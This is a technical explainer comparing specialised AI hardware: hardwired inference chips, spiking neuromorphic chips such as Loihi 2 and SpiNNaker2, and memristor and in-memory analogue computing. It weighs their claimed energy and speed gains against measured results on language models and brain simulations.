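Specialised chips already help to build leading AI models, but they have not given their users an obvious lead in capability. Google has designed its own chips for more than a decade and has the most computing capacity, yet OpenAI has stayed at the frontier mostly with GPUs. This is weak evidence about what chips can do, because the companies also differ in money, data and staff, and Google uses much of its capacity for other purposes. Still, it suggests that moving from GPUs to TPUs changes the pace of progress far less than people might have expected in 2017 from a 15- to 30-fold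 lead.

### The risk of specialising

A new chip takes years to design and build, and models can change in the meantime. When Google's engineers presented the TPU study in June 2017, about 90% of the TPU's workload came from two older kinds of network, multilayer perceptrons and LSTMs. Another Google team published the transformer the same month. TPUs also worked well for transformers, which consist mostly of matrix multiplication too, but a chip with an LSTM fixed in its circuits would have become obsolete.

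The HC1 had a milder version of this problem. Willison (2026) points out in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that its Llama model dates from July 2024, so the model was 19 months old when the chip came out. Taalas also had to invent its own 3-bit number format because the industry had not yet settled on a standard. It is switching to a 4-bit format for HC2.

Taalas changes only two of the chip's more than 100 layers for each new model, and Bajic says the company can turn a new model into a chip in two months. That would suit a model people expect to use for a year or more, but it would be much less suitable for research, because researchers may want to change a model several times a day.

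Transformers have dominated language modelling for years, as supporters of specialised chips also point out, but their internal design has changed a lot. Patel and Singh calculate that, with 128,000 tokens of context, the key-value cache takes 68.7 GB for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and 17.2 GB for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, both of which are transformers. Llama 3 needs less because its attention heads, the units that draw on earlier tokens, share parts of the cache. A chip with memory sized for Llama 2 would therefore have four times the cache space Llama 3 needs. The switch to models with many experts instead increased the storage needed for a given amount of arithmetic.

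GPUs have also become more specialised, which narrows the gap between them and chips built only for neural networks. NVIDIA's tensor cores are matrix units inside the GPU. They use a systolic method much like the TPU's, although the weights move through the grid instead of staying in place. The H100 added support for 8-bit numbers for transformers, and the next generation added 4-bit ones. A developer can get much of the benefit of a matrix chip and still run unusual code on the same GPU. The larger remaining gains come from changing where the weights are stored, as Groq, Cerebras and Taalas have done.

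The big GPU makers have started paying for the technology behind those gains. NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 for a reported $20 billion. It unveiled a Groq 3 chip the following March, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). AMD completed its purchase of Taalas in November 2026 for about $2.9 billion, up to $1.4 billion of it conditional, as 박 (2026) reported in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*.

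AMD (2026) plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs in one system. Such a system could use GPUs to read prompts, which they already do efficiently, and specialised chips to generate answers. Developers could also keep training and testing new architectures on GPUs, and move a model to fixed hardware once they expect to use it long enough to recoup the cost of the chips.

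## Spiking neuromorphic chips

The chips in the previous section run the same neural networks as GPUs. Spiking chips suit a different kind of network, whose units send a signal, called a spike, only when an internal state crosses a threshold. Supporters expect large energy savings because the chip does almost no work for a unit that isn't sending one. The actual savings depend on how often the units spike and how much energy each spike takes to process.

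### What counts as neuromorphic

The American engineer Carver Mead introduced the word "neuromorphic" in the late 1980s for analogue circuits that imitated nerve cells directly. Mead ran transistors at very low voltages, where the current rises exponentially with the voltage, much as it does in the membrane of a nerve cell. A few machines still imitate neurons with analogue circuits, such as BrainScaleS at Heidelberg University, which gives every neuron its own circuit. Most of today's spiking chips are digital and imitate only the organisation of nervous tissue.

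People now use the word "neuromorphic" loosely. In *Modeling and Optimizing Performance Bottlenecks for Neuromorphic Accelerators*, Yik, Gallego Gomez and colleagues (2025) point out that it also covers memristor crossbars, but they use it more narrowly, for chips with an array of small cores that each have their own memory and send one another messages only when a unit is active. Some chips that companies call "brain-inspired" don't fit this description. IBM's NorthPole, for example, keeps memory beside its arithmetic units but runs ordinary neural networks and sends no spikes.

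### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Researchers call the units of a spiking network neurons. The most common type, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, stores a single number as its state. At each time step the state shrinks by a fixed fraction (the leak), and the neuron adds its new input:

new state = β × old state + input

If the new state reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and its state returns to 0. Suppose β is 0.9, the threshold is 1 and the input is 0.4 at every step:

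| Step | New state | Spike? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 | No |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.76 | No |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.4 = 1.084 | Yes, and the state returns to 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 | No |

This neuron fires on every third step. With an input of 0.8 it would fire on every second step. With an input of 0.1 or less it would never fire, because the leak would stop the state from reaching 1.

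The input comes from other neurons through weighted connections, and the neuron adds up the weights of the connections that have just delivered a spike. A spike always counts as 1, so the chip doesn't need to multiply. If 100 of a neuron's 1,000 connections deliver a spike, the chip does 100 additions, where a conventional network would do 1,000 multiply-accumulates. But those 100 additions cover only one time step, and a network often needs several because a single step shows only whether the input was large enough to cause a spike.

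Real systems add details to this rule. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Nourse and Quinn (2026) let the effect of each incoming spike fade over several steps and made each neuron wait before it could fire again.

### How the chips store state and send spikes

Loihi 2, a research chip that Intel introduced in 2021, has 120 cores that can each simulate up to 8,192 neurons. Each core's memory holds the states of its neurons and the weights of their incoming connections. When a neuron fires, its core sends a message through a grid of routers, first horizontally and then vertically, and the receiving core looks up the matching weights and adds them to the inputs of its neurons (Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha, 2026, *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2*). All the cores have to finish a time step before the next one begins, so the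 slowest core determines how long each step takes.

Spikes on Loihi 2 can also carry a whole number, which the receiving core multiplies by the weight. These "graded" spikes make the chip more useful for ordinary AI models, but they require the multiplications that simple spikes avoid.

SpiNNaker2, developed in Manchester and Dresden, is more flexible. Each chip has 152 small ARM processors running software that simulates neurons. According to Nourse and Quinn, each processor has about 92 kilobytes for its neurons and their connections, so the more connections each neuron has, the fewer neurons the processor can hold.

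Intel's largest neuromorphic system, Hala Point, contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and can simulate 1.15 billion neurons. A language model's size depends on its number of weights, which correspond to connections rather than neurons. Hala Point can hold up to 128 billion connections, less than 5% of the number of weights in Kimi K3.

Intel's researchers were still working with Loihi 2 in 2026, and the websites that give specifications for a Loihi 3 are unreliable. Timcheck and colleagues at Intel call Loihi 2 the company's neuromorphic research chip and plan to publish a fuller performance model of it. They also acknowledge that mainstream adoption of neuromorphic hardware has been slow, partly because GPUs have much better software and far more developers.

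### When spikes save energy

*ShiftLIF* (2026) gives a simple formula for the energy of a spiking layer. Per connection, it amounts to:

E = T × s × (E_add + E_move + E_weight)

T is the number of time steps and s is the firing rate, the share of neurons that fire at each step. The terms in brackets are the energies needed to add a weight, move a spike and read the weight from memory. For each connection, a conventional network does one multiply-accumulate and needs to read the weight only once.

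As an illustration, suppose an addition costs 1 unit of energy, a low-precision multiply-accumulate costs 3, and reading the weight and moving the data cost 10 in either network. With a firing rate of 20%, the comparison depends heavily on the number of steps:

| Time steps | Additions per connection | Spiking energy ÷ conventional energy, arithmetic only | The same, with data movement |
|---|---|---|---|
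| 1 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.53 | 1.35 |

With eight steps, the spiking network uses a third more total energy than the conventional one, although it uses about half as much for arithmetic alone. Its total energy is lower only if T × s is below about 1.2. The table leaves out batching, which would help the conventional chip.

Many papers have made spiking networks look better by counting only arithmetic, or by comparing them with a conventional network that uses unnecessarily precise numbers. A fairer comparison is with a quantised network, which stores its numbers in a few bits. *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?* (2023) finds that a spiking network with T time steps is comparable to a conventional one whose activations, the numbers passed between layers, have T bits. The conventional network can express more, because four bits can represent 16 values,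 while the number of spikes in four steps can only range from 0 to 4.

The energy a spiking network uses for memory can outweigh what it saves on arithmetic. *STEP* (2025) compared a spiking transformer with a quantised one in an energy model. The spiking version had a small advantage in arithmetic but used more energy overall. A spiking network has to keep a precise state for every neuron and update it over many time steps, while a quantised network writes each result once in a compact format. *SpikeQ* (2026) estimates that memory accounts for 79% of the energy used by full-precision spiking networks, mostly for reading weights. Using fewer bits per weight reduces that energy, but not the energy needed to move each spike.

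In other calculations, spiking networks use less energy. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (2024) compared spiking image-recognition networks with quantised networks of matching capacity. The spiking versions used 59 to 87% as much energy in all 12 configurations, under a single assumption about the energy needed to move spikes. *Energy-Efficient and Dequantization-Free Q-LLMs* (2025) reports that a spiking language model would use up to 78.5% less energy than one compressed with GPTQ, a method that quantises only the weights. That figure comes from a model of a chip with memory spread among its cores, and the advantage would be smaller against a network that also had quantised activations.

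Measurements on real chips support parts of both cases. Yik and colleagues tested Loihi 2 and two commercial chips, BrainChip's AKD1000 and SynSense's Speck. Training networks to be less active made them up to 4.29 times as fast and cut their energy use by a factor of up to 4.36 with no loss of accuracy, so sparse activity saves energy on hardware built for it. But reading weights usually still used the most resources, and a network's average activity was a poor guide to its speed. A network can be 90% inactive and still run slowly if most of its spikes go to one core, because all the others have to wait. Wide layers also cause problems because they have to be spread over more cores, so each message has to reach more places. In the team's analysis, doubling the width of a network whose cores are already full increases message traffic eightfold.

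### A language model on Loihi 2

*Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design used in the best-known test of a language model on a neuromorphic chip. The model's main weights can only be −1, 0 or +1, apart from a scaling factor, so the chip adds, subtracts or skips each incoming number. The model replaces attention, the part of a transformer that uses information from earlier tokens, with a state of fixed size, so it needs no key-value cache and runs equally fast however long the text gets.

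This suits Loihi 2 well, but the model isn't strictly a spiking network, because its units pass 16-bit numbers to one another instead of all-or-nothing spikes. The test therefore mostly measures the effect of keeping weights and state next to the circuits that do the arithmetic.

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, put the 24 blocks of a 370-million-weight version on 24 chips. They compared it with two transformers of 400 and 500 million weights on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU board for robots and similar devices. Their preliminary result was up to three times the throughput with half the energy. Zhu and colleagues later published better figures:

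| System | Tokens per second | Millijoules per token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers on the Jetson | 13 to 15 | about 720 to 1,200 | Measured |
| Loihi 2, 24 chips | 41.5 | 405 | Measured |
| Loihi 2, one-chip estimate | 71.3 | 59 | One block measured, the rest calculated |
| Loihi 2, later figure | 59.4 | 70.8 | One-chip estimate plus 20% for links between chips |

The later figure, summarised in the paper as four times the throughput and a tenth of the energy, does not come from a faster run of the whole model. Dividing 71.3 by 1.2 gives 59.4, and multiplying 59 by 1.2 gives 70.8. The one-chip estimate assumes that only one chip at a time draws more than idle power while the model generates text. Measured energy use across the 24 chips was 405 millijoules per token, nearly seven times that estimate. Abreu and colleagues expect further optimisation to close the gap.

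That figure excludes the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, which did not run on the chips. The output layer would need another seven chips, for a total of 31. At that density, all of Hala Point would hold a model with about 14 billion weights, and Kimi K3 would need about 200 systems of that size.

The Jetson could also have done better if its transformers had used 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones. It would have had far less data to read, and might have used less energy per token than the 24 Loihi 2 chips. Qwen2-500M, one of the two models on the Jetson, was also more accurate than the MatMul-free model. It averaged 51.1% on six multiple-choice tests, compared with 39.6% for the MatMul-free model and about 33% for random guessing. Better training probably explains much of that difference, because a transformer that Zhu and colleagues trained on the same data as the MatMul-free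 model scored only 41.1%.

The comparison with an H100 is even less informative. Abreu and colleagues report that a 370-million-weight transformer ran on an H100 at 22 tokens a second and used about 5.5 joules per token. Chen got 62 tokens a second from a model about 20 times larger, so software overhead probably took up most of the time in the test of the smaller model. With 64 requests at once, Verma's H100 used 0.091 joules per token for the larger model, less than a quarter of what Loihi 2 used for the small one. Loihi 2 also lost its energy advantage when reading long prompts. At 16,000 tokens, an H100 running the same MatMul-free model used about a quarter as much energy per token as Loihi 2.

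Loihi 2 has a plausible advantage for a device that serves one user on a few watts. Larger gains remain projections. Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, trained a version of the model in which many activations are zero, cutting the arithmetic by up to 76%. They calculated from the earlier Loihi 2 results that it could reach up to 37 times the throughput of a transformer on the Jetson, but they did not run it on the chip.

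### Language models with real spikes

Other researchers have built language models whose units do send all-or-nothing spikes. *SymbolicLight V1* (Liu, 2026) describes one with 194 million weights, trained from scratch. About 90% of the outputs from its first spiking stage were zero in samples taken during training. The model passes ordinary numbers from layer to layer alongside the spikes, because spikes alone have tended to give worse results.

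On an RTX 2080 Ti, a GPU from 2018, the spiking model generated 22.8 tokens a second, while a GPT-2 model of similar size generated 91.5. The spiking model used roughly 2,848 millijoules per token, about three times GPT-2's 905. Liu's software multiplies by the zeros instead of skipping them, so the GPU did all the computation of a conventional network and also updated the spiking neurons.

Skipping the zeros on a GPU is difficult. Richter and colleagues explain that a GPU's threads carry out the same instruction together and that its memory is fastest when it reads long, continuous blocks. Zeros scattered at random disrupt both the shared execution and the continuous reads. Liu's result therefore shows that spikes don't help on a GPU, but it doesn't show that they would fail on a neuromorphic chip.

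The model predicted text 7.7% worse than the GPT-2 of similar size, measured by perplexity, and about as well as a GPT-2 with only 123 million weights. A spiking chip would have to make up for the energy used by the model's extra weights before it saved any.

A second approach converts an existing model. In *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 7 to 14 billion weights, including versions of Llama and Qwen. Their method rounds each activation to a whole number, then sends that many spikes over several time steps. Allowing negative spikes halves the number of steps, and setting small activations to zero lowers the firing rate. They report up to 13 times less energy use than a 4-bit version of the same model, with similar test scores. They offer the design as inspiration for the next generation of neuromorphic chips, but measuring how much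 energy it would save on such a chip requires running the model on one.

### The race to simulate a piece of cortex

Language models suit GPUs, so a fairer test for neuromorphic machines might be simulating real nervous tissue. The standard benchmark is a 2014 model of the neurons beneath one square millimetre of cortex, the brain's outer layer, with on the order of 100,000 neurons and a billion connections. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collects results published between 2018 and 2023, as research groups competed to run the model faster and with less energy. The table gives some of these results. A time below one second means the simulation ran faster than real tissue, and a synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one connection.

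| Year | Machine | Time to simulate one second | Microjoules per synaptic event | Manufacturing process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 CPU servers | 2.5 s | 9.9 | 22 nm |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 s | 4.4 | 130 nm |
| 2018 | One V100 GPU | 1.8 s | 0.47 | 12 nm |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1.0 s | 0.60 | 130 nm |
| 2022 | 2 CPU servers | 0.53 s | 0.48 | 7 nm |
| 2022 | 345 FPGA nodes | 0.25 s | 0.28 | 28 nm |
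| 2023 | One RTX 4090 GPU | 0.27 s | 0.074 | 5 nm |
| 2023 | 35 FPGA boards | 0.05 s | 0.048 | 28 nm |

SpiNNaker is the predecessor of SpiNNaker2. FPGAs are chips whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture, here to imitate a neuromorphic design.

The fastest system changed several times. SpiNNaker reached real-time speed in 2019, but an ordinary GPU had overtaken it by 2021. Two CPU servers then outpaced the GPUs, and an FPGA machine outpaced the CPUs. In 2023, a single gaming GPU nearly matched the FPGA machine's speed with about a quarter of the energy, and a new FPGA cluster outpaced both the same year.

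Older manufacturing processes explain part of this. SpiNNaker kept up with chips made on a process about ten times finer, and Senk and colleagues estimate that the specialised designs would beat recent CPUs and GPUs if they used equally modern processes. That is a good argument for the designs, but GPUs get modern processes first because they sell in huge numbers, so a neuromorphic chip with a small market may never catch up.

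GPUs are also limited by the time it takes to start each job. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and one of the GPU programs has to start four small jobs per step. Starting all four takes at least 10 microseconds, so the GPU can't run faster than about ten times real time, however fast its arithmetic is. The last FPGA cluster ran at 20 times real time.

A machine can pass the benchmark without storing a separate weight for each connection, because one average weight for each group of neurons gives acceptable statistics. This saves a lot of memory, but a network without individual weights can't learn. The benchmark also doesn't require the simulated tissue to do anything useful, so a faster simulation helps neuroscientists but isn't a more capable AI.

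### Robots, sensors and ordinary processors

Neuromorphic chips have shown their largest measured advantages over conventional chips on small networks that run continuously. Nourse and Quinn built a ring of spiking neurons that could control repetitive movements in a robot, and ran it on the neuromorphic chip SpiNNaker2, on a consumer CPU and on a consumer GPU. SpiNNaker2 took 5 to 12 microseconds per step, while the others took 1.1 to 2.4 milliseconds. For 150 steps, SpiNNaker2 used 0.3 to 0.8 millijoules, compared with 2.1 to 2.6 joules for the CPU and 15 to 18 joules for the GPU.

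These advantages of several thousandfold come partly from weak baselines. The CPU was a quad-core model from 2012, and neither it nor the GPU ran software optimised for the task. The GPU took about 2.4 milliseconds per step whether the ring had 4 neurons or 512, so it must have spent nearly all of that time on overhead. SpiNNaker2 also used 10 to 100 times as much energy as the others to load the network and read out the results, which outweighed the savings in such a short run. A robot that loads its network once and runs it all day would keep most of the savings.

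Spiking chips are also well suited to sensors. Xu and colleagues cite 0.7 to 15 milliwatts for Speck in typical vision tasks, and 0.42 milliwatts when nothing is happening. A battery-powered camera can benefit greatly from this low power use, but the networks involved are tiny by the standards of general AI.

Even at running spiking networks, a conventional processor with modest changes can sometimes beat neuromorphic chips. *SpikeStream* (Manoni, Scheffler and colleagues, 2025) ran a spiking network on eight small programmable cores. This was inefficient at first because only one instruction in eight in the innermost loop added a weight, while the rest located the next weight or managed the loop. Using an extension that automatically fetches weights from a list of the neurons that fired raised the use of the arithmetic units from about 9% to 52%.

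In a detailed simulation of one layer of an image-recognition network, the improved cores took 217 milliseconds, 2.38 times as fast as Intel's first Loihi. LSMCore, a specialised spiking processor, was 4.71 times faster than the improved cores but used 3.46 times as much energy. The comparison isn't entirely fair to LSMCore, because its 40-nanometre manufacturing process is much older than the 12-nanometre one in the simulation. Loihi's 14-nanometre process is similar to the simulated one.

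These cores can run other programs too. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (Scheffler, 2026) describes a working 432-core system with this kind of extension, which handles both sparse and ordinary calculations efficiently. If conventional processors can skip inactive units this efficiently, a separate spiking chip needs another advantage, such as very low idle power.

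### Training a network that spikes

Developers train ordinary networks by calculating a gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Spikes make this difficult. In the earlier example, the neuron's state was 0.76 at the second step. Raising it to 0.77 would change nothing, because the neuron still wouldn't fire. The gradient of a spike is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist, so it can't show which way to adjust the weights.

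The usual solution is a surrogate gradient. The network sends real spikes when it runs, but the training software pretends that each spike depends smoothly on the state. Liu uses this function, where a is the distance between the state and the threshold:

surrogate gradient = 1 / (1 + (2a)²)

For the states 0.4, 0.76 and 1.084, it gives about 0.41, 0.81 and 0.97. A neuron close to its threshold therefore gets the strongest adjustments. The gradient is not strictly correct, but it usually points in a useful direction.

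Training a spiking network by working backwards through its time steps takes more memory than training a conventional network of the same size, because the software has to store the neurons' states from every step. Liu therefore had to use smaller batches for the spiking model than for GPT-2. Developers can avoid this problem by training an ordinary network and converting it to a spiking one, as Xu and colleagues did, but many conversion methods need a large number of time steps to preserve accuracy.

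Both methods rely on conventional hardware. Liu trained on four NVIDIA A800 GPUs, and Xu and colleagues started with models that other companies had already trained. A better spiking chip would make such models cheaper to run but would not speed up the original training.

Loihi 2 can learn on the chip, adjusting its weights while it operates, using rules that depend only on information available at each connection. A common rule strengthens a connection when its spike arrives just before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens it when the spike arrives just after. Some versions add a shared signal, such as a reward. The chip doesn't need to store a long history or send errors back through the network, so it could keep learning from experience on very little power.

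A local rule has little information about how one weight affects the final answer of a network with many layers. None of the language models above learned this way. Studying learning in realistic brain models also takes a lot of computing, because learning unfolds over minutes or hours of simulated time. Senk and colleagues report that such experiments are not yet feasible on networks larger than their benchmark. An effective local rule might help with the long-term memory that GPT-5 lacked, and that would matter more for general AI than cheaper inference. Researchers can look for one on GPUs as well as on neuromorphic chips, but they have not yet found one that trains large language models as well as gradients do.

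## Memristors and computing inside memory

Spiking chips keep the weights close to the circuits that do the arithmetic, but reading the weights can still take more time and energy than any other step. In-memory computing removes that step by using the devices that store the weights to do the multiplication, so the weights never move. Memristors are the best-known of these devices, but several other kinds of memory can work the same way.

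### What a memristor is

The American engineer Leon Chua proposed the memristor in 1971 on theoretical grounds. In an ordinary resistor, the voltage V equals the current I times a fixed resistance. In Chua's device, the resistance M depends on q, the total charge that has passed through it:

V = M(q) × I

When the current stops, q stops changing, so the device keeps its last resistance. In 2008 researchers at HP Labs announced that they had built a memristor from a thin layer of titanium dioxide between two metal contacts. A strong enough voltage moves gaps in the oxide's atomic structure and changes the resistance, while a weaker voltage reads the resistance and leaves it almost unchanged. Some physicists dispute that this is the device Chua described. Engineers now use the word "memristor" for almost any two-terminal device that keeps the resistance they set.

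| Memory | What holds the number | Without power | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistive memory (ReRAM) | Displaced atoms in an oxide | Keeps it | Slow, and wears the device out |
| Phase-change memory | The share of the material that is crystalline | Keeps it, but drifts | Slow, and wears the device out |
| Flash | Charge trapped inside a transistor | Keeps it | Slow, and wears the device out |
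| Gain cell | Charge on a capacitor | Loses it within milliseconds or seconds | Fast, with little wear |

"Memristor" usually means ReRAM. Phase-change devices, like those in the brain-surface chip, also fit the looser definition. Flash and gain cells don't, because both rely on transistors, which have at least three terminals.

### How a crossbar multiplies

A crossbar is a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory device at each crossing. Each device holds a weight as its conductance G, which is one divided by its resistance. The inputs arrive as voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through a device is its conductance times the voltage, which does the multiplication. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that enter a column wire add up, which does the addition. The current leaving column j is therefore:

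I_j = Σ_i G_ij × V_i

Here is a grid with two rows and two columns, with conductances in microsiemens (µS) and currents in microamperes (µA):

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.1 V | 10 µS gives 1 µA | 20 µS gives 2 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.2 V | 30 µS gives 6 µA | 5 µS gives 1 µA |
| Total | **7 µA** | **3 µA** |

All four multiplications and both additions happen at once. A 512 by 512 grid would do 262,144 multiply-accumulates in one step. Conductance can't be negative, so many designs use two devices for each weight and subtract one current from the other.

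The devices are also small. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Enabling Energy-Efficient Deployment of Large Language Models on Memristor Crossbar* that GPT-3's 175 billion weights would need 274 square millimetres of ReRAM cells, about a third of the area of an H100. SRAM, the on-chip memory that Groq and Cerebras use, would need 27,440 square millimetres on the same manufacturing process. ReRAM also keeps its contents without power, which would suit models like Kimi K3 that leave most of their weights unused for any one token.

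### Conversion between analogue and digital

The cells are only a small part of such a chip. Wang and colleagues calculated that GPT-3 would fill 2,777 chips of an older memristor design called ISAAC, largely because of the circuits around each crossbar. A digital-to-analogue converter has to turn each input into a voltage, and an analogue-to-digital converter (ADC) has to turn each column's current back into a number.

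Precise ADCs take up a lot of area and use a lot of energy, so designers use ones with few levels. A 4-bit ADC can output only 16 values. If it covers 0 to 15 µA, it reads the currents in the example correctly as 7 and 3. If another column in the same array sometimes produces 60 µA, the designer can keep the narrow range and record 60 as 15, or widen the range to 60 µA, which puts the levels 4 µA apart and rounds 7 and 3 to 8 and 4.

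Wire resistance makes the conversion problem worse. Wires lose voltage along their length, so devices at the far end of a row receive less than the intended input, and the error grows with the size of the array. One design uses arrays of only 64 by 64 for this reason. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights would fill 4,096 arrays of that size, and each array's partial results need their own conversion before digital circuits can add them together.

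Estimates of the remaining advantage vary widely. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, cite projections of 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an A100 for models that fit on the chip. Wang and colleagues simulated their own design, which handles every operation in a language model, and found that it used 69% less energy than TPUs and GPUs. That is only about a 3.2-fold gain in energy efficiency, although the space and time savings were larger.

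None of these projections carries over directly to a busy data centre, where batching already spreads the energy of moving weights over many requests.

### Imperfect devices

An analogue device has to hold one of many values, rather than just the 0 or 1 of a digital memory cell, and it does so imprecisely. Programming sets the conductance only approximately, each reading adds random noise, and some devices get permanently stuck at one value. A few large weights also reduce precision, because the conductance range has to include them, which leaves only a small part of it for all the other weights. In Karfakis and Gupta's simulations, devices that could in principle take any conductance gave only about 4 bits of precision one day after programming.

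Phase-change devices also drift, mostly in the same direction. A chip can correct the average loss by scaling up its output, but individual devices drift at different rates. Eventually the operator has to reprogram the weights, which uses energy and adds wear.

Errors that stay the same can do more damage than errors that vary. Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, studied image generators, which start from random noise and clean it up over many steps. They based their error model on measurements of flash chips and checked it against 100 of them. The same faulty weights are used in every step, so their errors tend to push the picture in the same direction each time. Adding some randomness to the early steps disrupted this pattern and cut a standard measure of image error by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.6 on three sets of larger images. The image generators ran in software, and each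 chip holds only 8.8 megabits, far too little for a whole model.

### Why attention needs a different memory

A transformer's trained weights stay fixed during inference, but attention also multiplies by numbers the model produces as it runs. For each token, the model calculates a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of earlier tokens, then uses the results to set how much of each earlier value to include. The model stores the keys and values in the key-value cache, which grows with every new token.

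A chip that did these multiplications in a ReRAM crossbar would have to write new keys and values into it for every token. Suppose the cache holds the latest 1,024 tokens and each device survives a million writes. The devices would wear out in about six months at the 62 tokens a second that Chen measured on an H100, and in 17 hours at the 17,000 tokens a second of Taalas's HC1. Most analogue designs therefore leave attention to digital circuits, so Amdahl's law limits how much they can save.

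Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2024), in *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models*, proposed gain cells instead. *Nature Computational Science* published the work in 2025. The design handles each token in these steps:

1. It empties one column of capacitors in each of two arrays, then charges them to hold the new key and value. This takes 15 nanoseconds.
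2. The query enters the first array as electrical pulses, with longer pulses for larger numbers. The array multiplies it by all the stored keys.
3. A circuit collects the charge from each column and sends out a new pulse of matching length. If the total is negative, it sends nothing.
4. These pulses enter the second array, which multiplies them by the stored values, and digital counters measure the results.

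The pulses go straight from one array to the next, so the design needs no analog-to-digital converter between them. After 1,024 tokens, the design starts overwriting the oldest column.

The whole process takes 65 nanoseconds in a circuit simulation. Compared with measurements on an RTX 4090 gaming GPU, attention was 300 times as fast and used 1/90,000 of the energy. That speedup implies the GPU took about 20 microseconds. Starting four small programs can take a GPU half that time, so the comparison probably reflects software overhead as well as data movement. The gains are for attention alone. Digital control and routing use about two thirds of the remaining energy in the simulated design.

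The model had to change to suit the circuit, because step 3 replaces softmax, which transformers normally use to turn comparisons into proportions. After further training, a simulated GPT-2 with 124 million weights came close to the original on most tests. On LAMBADA, which measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, it scored 27.9%, compared with 32.6% for the original.

The stored charge also leaks away. The silicon version loses 63% of it in 5 milliseconds, which is long enough if the chip only computes attention. In a complete model that took a millisecond per token, the cache would fade after about five tokens. Leroux and colleagues expect newer oxide transistors to hold the charge up to a thousand times longer, and they base their estimate of the chip's area on those transistors.

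Chip area could be a problem for long contexts. One attention unit stores about 131,000 numbers in half a square millimetre. At that density, Llama 3's cache for 128,000 tokens would cover about 33,000 square millimetres, or 40 times the area of an H100, unless manufacturers can stack the cells in layers.

### The largest models on real analogue hardware

IBM has published the strongest results on working chips, using phase-change memory. In 2023 its researchers ran a speech-recognition network with about 45 million weights on more than 140 million devices across five chips, with accuracy close to the software version's. This appears to be the largest model with a published accuracy result on real analogue memory, although companies may have run larger ones privately.

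The largest transformer with such a result is smaller, at 7.1 million weights. *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* describes running it on one IBM chip, using four devices for each weight, or 28.3 million in total. Its average accuracy on seven tests of language understanding was 1.8% below the software version's. ALBERT uses the same weights in all 12 of its layers, and a model with the same layers but no sharing would have needed about 85 million. The sharing also made the test demanding, because errors in the weights affected the result 12 times in a row.

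Llama-3.1-8B is nearly 180 times the size of the speech network, and Kimi K3 is about 62,000 times its size. Commercial memristor chips are still at about the speech network's scale. Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, reports that the American company TetraMem has finished designing the MLX300, a ReRAM chip that holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights. Llama-3.1-8B would need 125 of them. TetraMem's target is more than 50 to 80 trillion operations a second per watt, while NVIDIA's B200 is specified at about 9 trillion for 4-bit numbers. If the MLX300 meets its target, it would be roughly six to nine times as efficient at chip level. TetraMem also built an experimental memristor chip with SK hynix and the University of Southern California, but Shilov (2026), in *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency*, judged that the partners had not shown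 the chip's full potential.

### Larger language models in simulation

Researchers have simulated models with up to 14 billion weights, about 300 times as many as the speech network has. In these simulations, analogue errors can ruin an unmodified model, but there are ways to prevent most of the damage.

One remedy is to train the model to tolerate errors. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) at IBM continued training existing language models while adding simulated analogue noise. Under noise, the resulting models were about as accurate as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. The drawback is that the extra training uses billions of tokens. It also makes the models easier to run at low precision on digital chips, so these competing chips get some of the benefit.

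Karfakis and Gupta avoid the retraining by storing the weights differently on the array, without changing what the layer calculates. If two columns would produce 8 and 0, the method stores mixtures of their weights so that both produce about 5.7, and digital circuits recover the 8 and the 0 afterwards. The ADC then needs to cover a range only up to about 5.7. The mixing also spreads out unusually large weights.

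With 6-bit ADCs and ReRAM one day after programming, the 14-billion-weight Phi-4 fell from 74.4% to 27.0% on four multiple-choice tests, close to random guessing. The method brought it back to 72.2% and added less than 1% to the number of operations. It works less well on small models. In a separate comparison under IBM's test conditions, it came close to IBM's retraining:

| Model | Unmodified | IBM's retraining | Karfakis and Gupta |
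|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.9% | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.4% | 45.5% | 42.8% |

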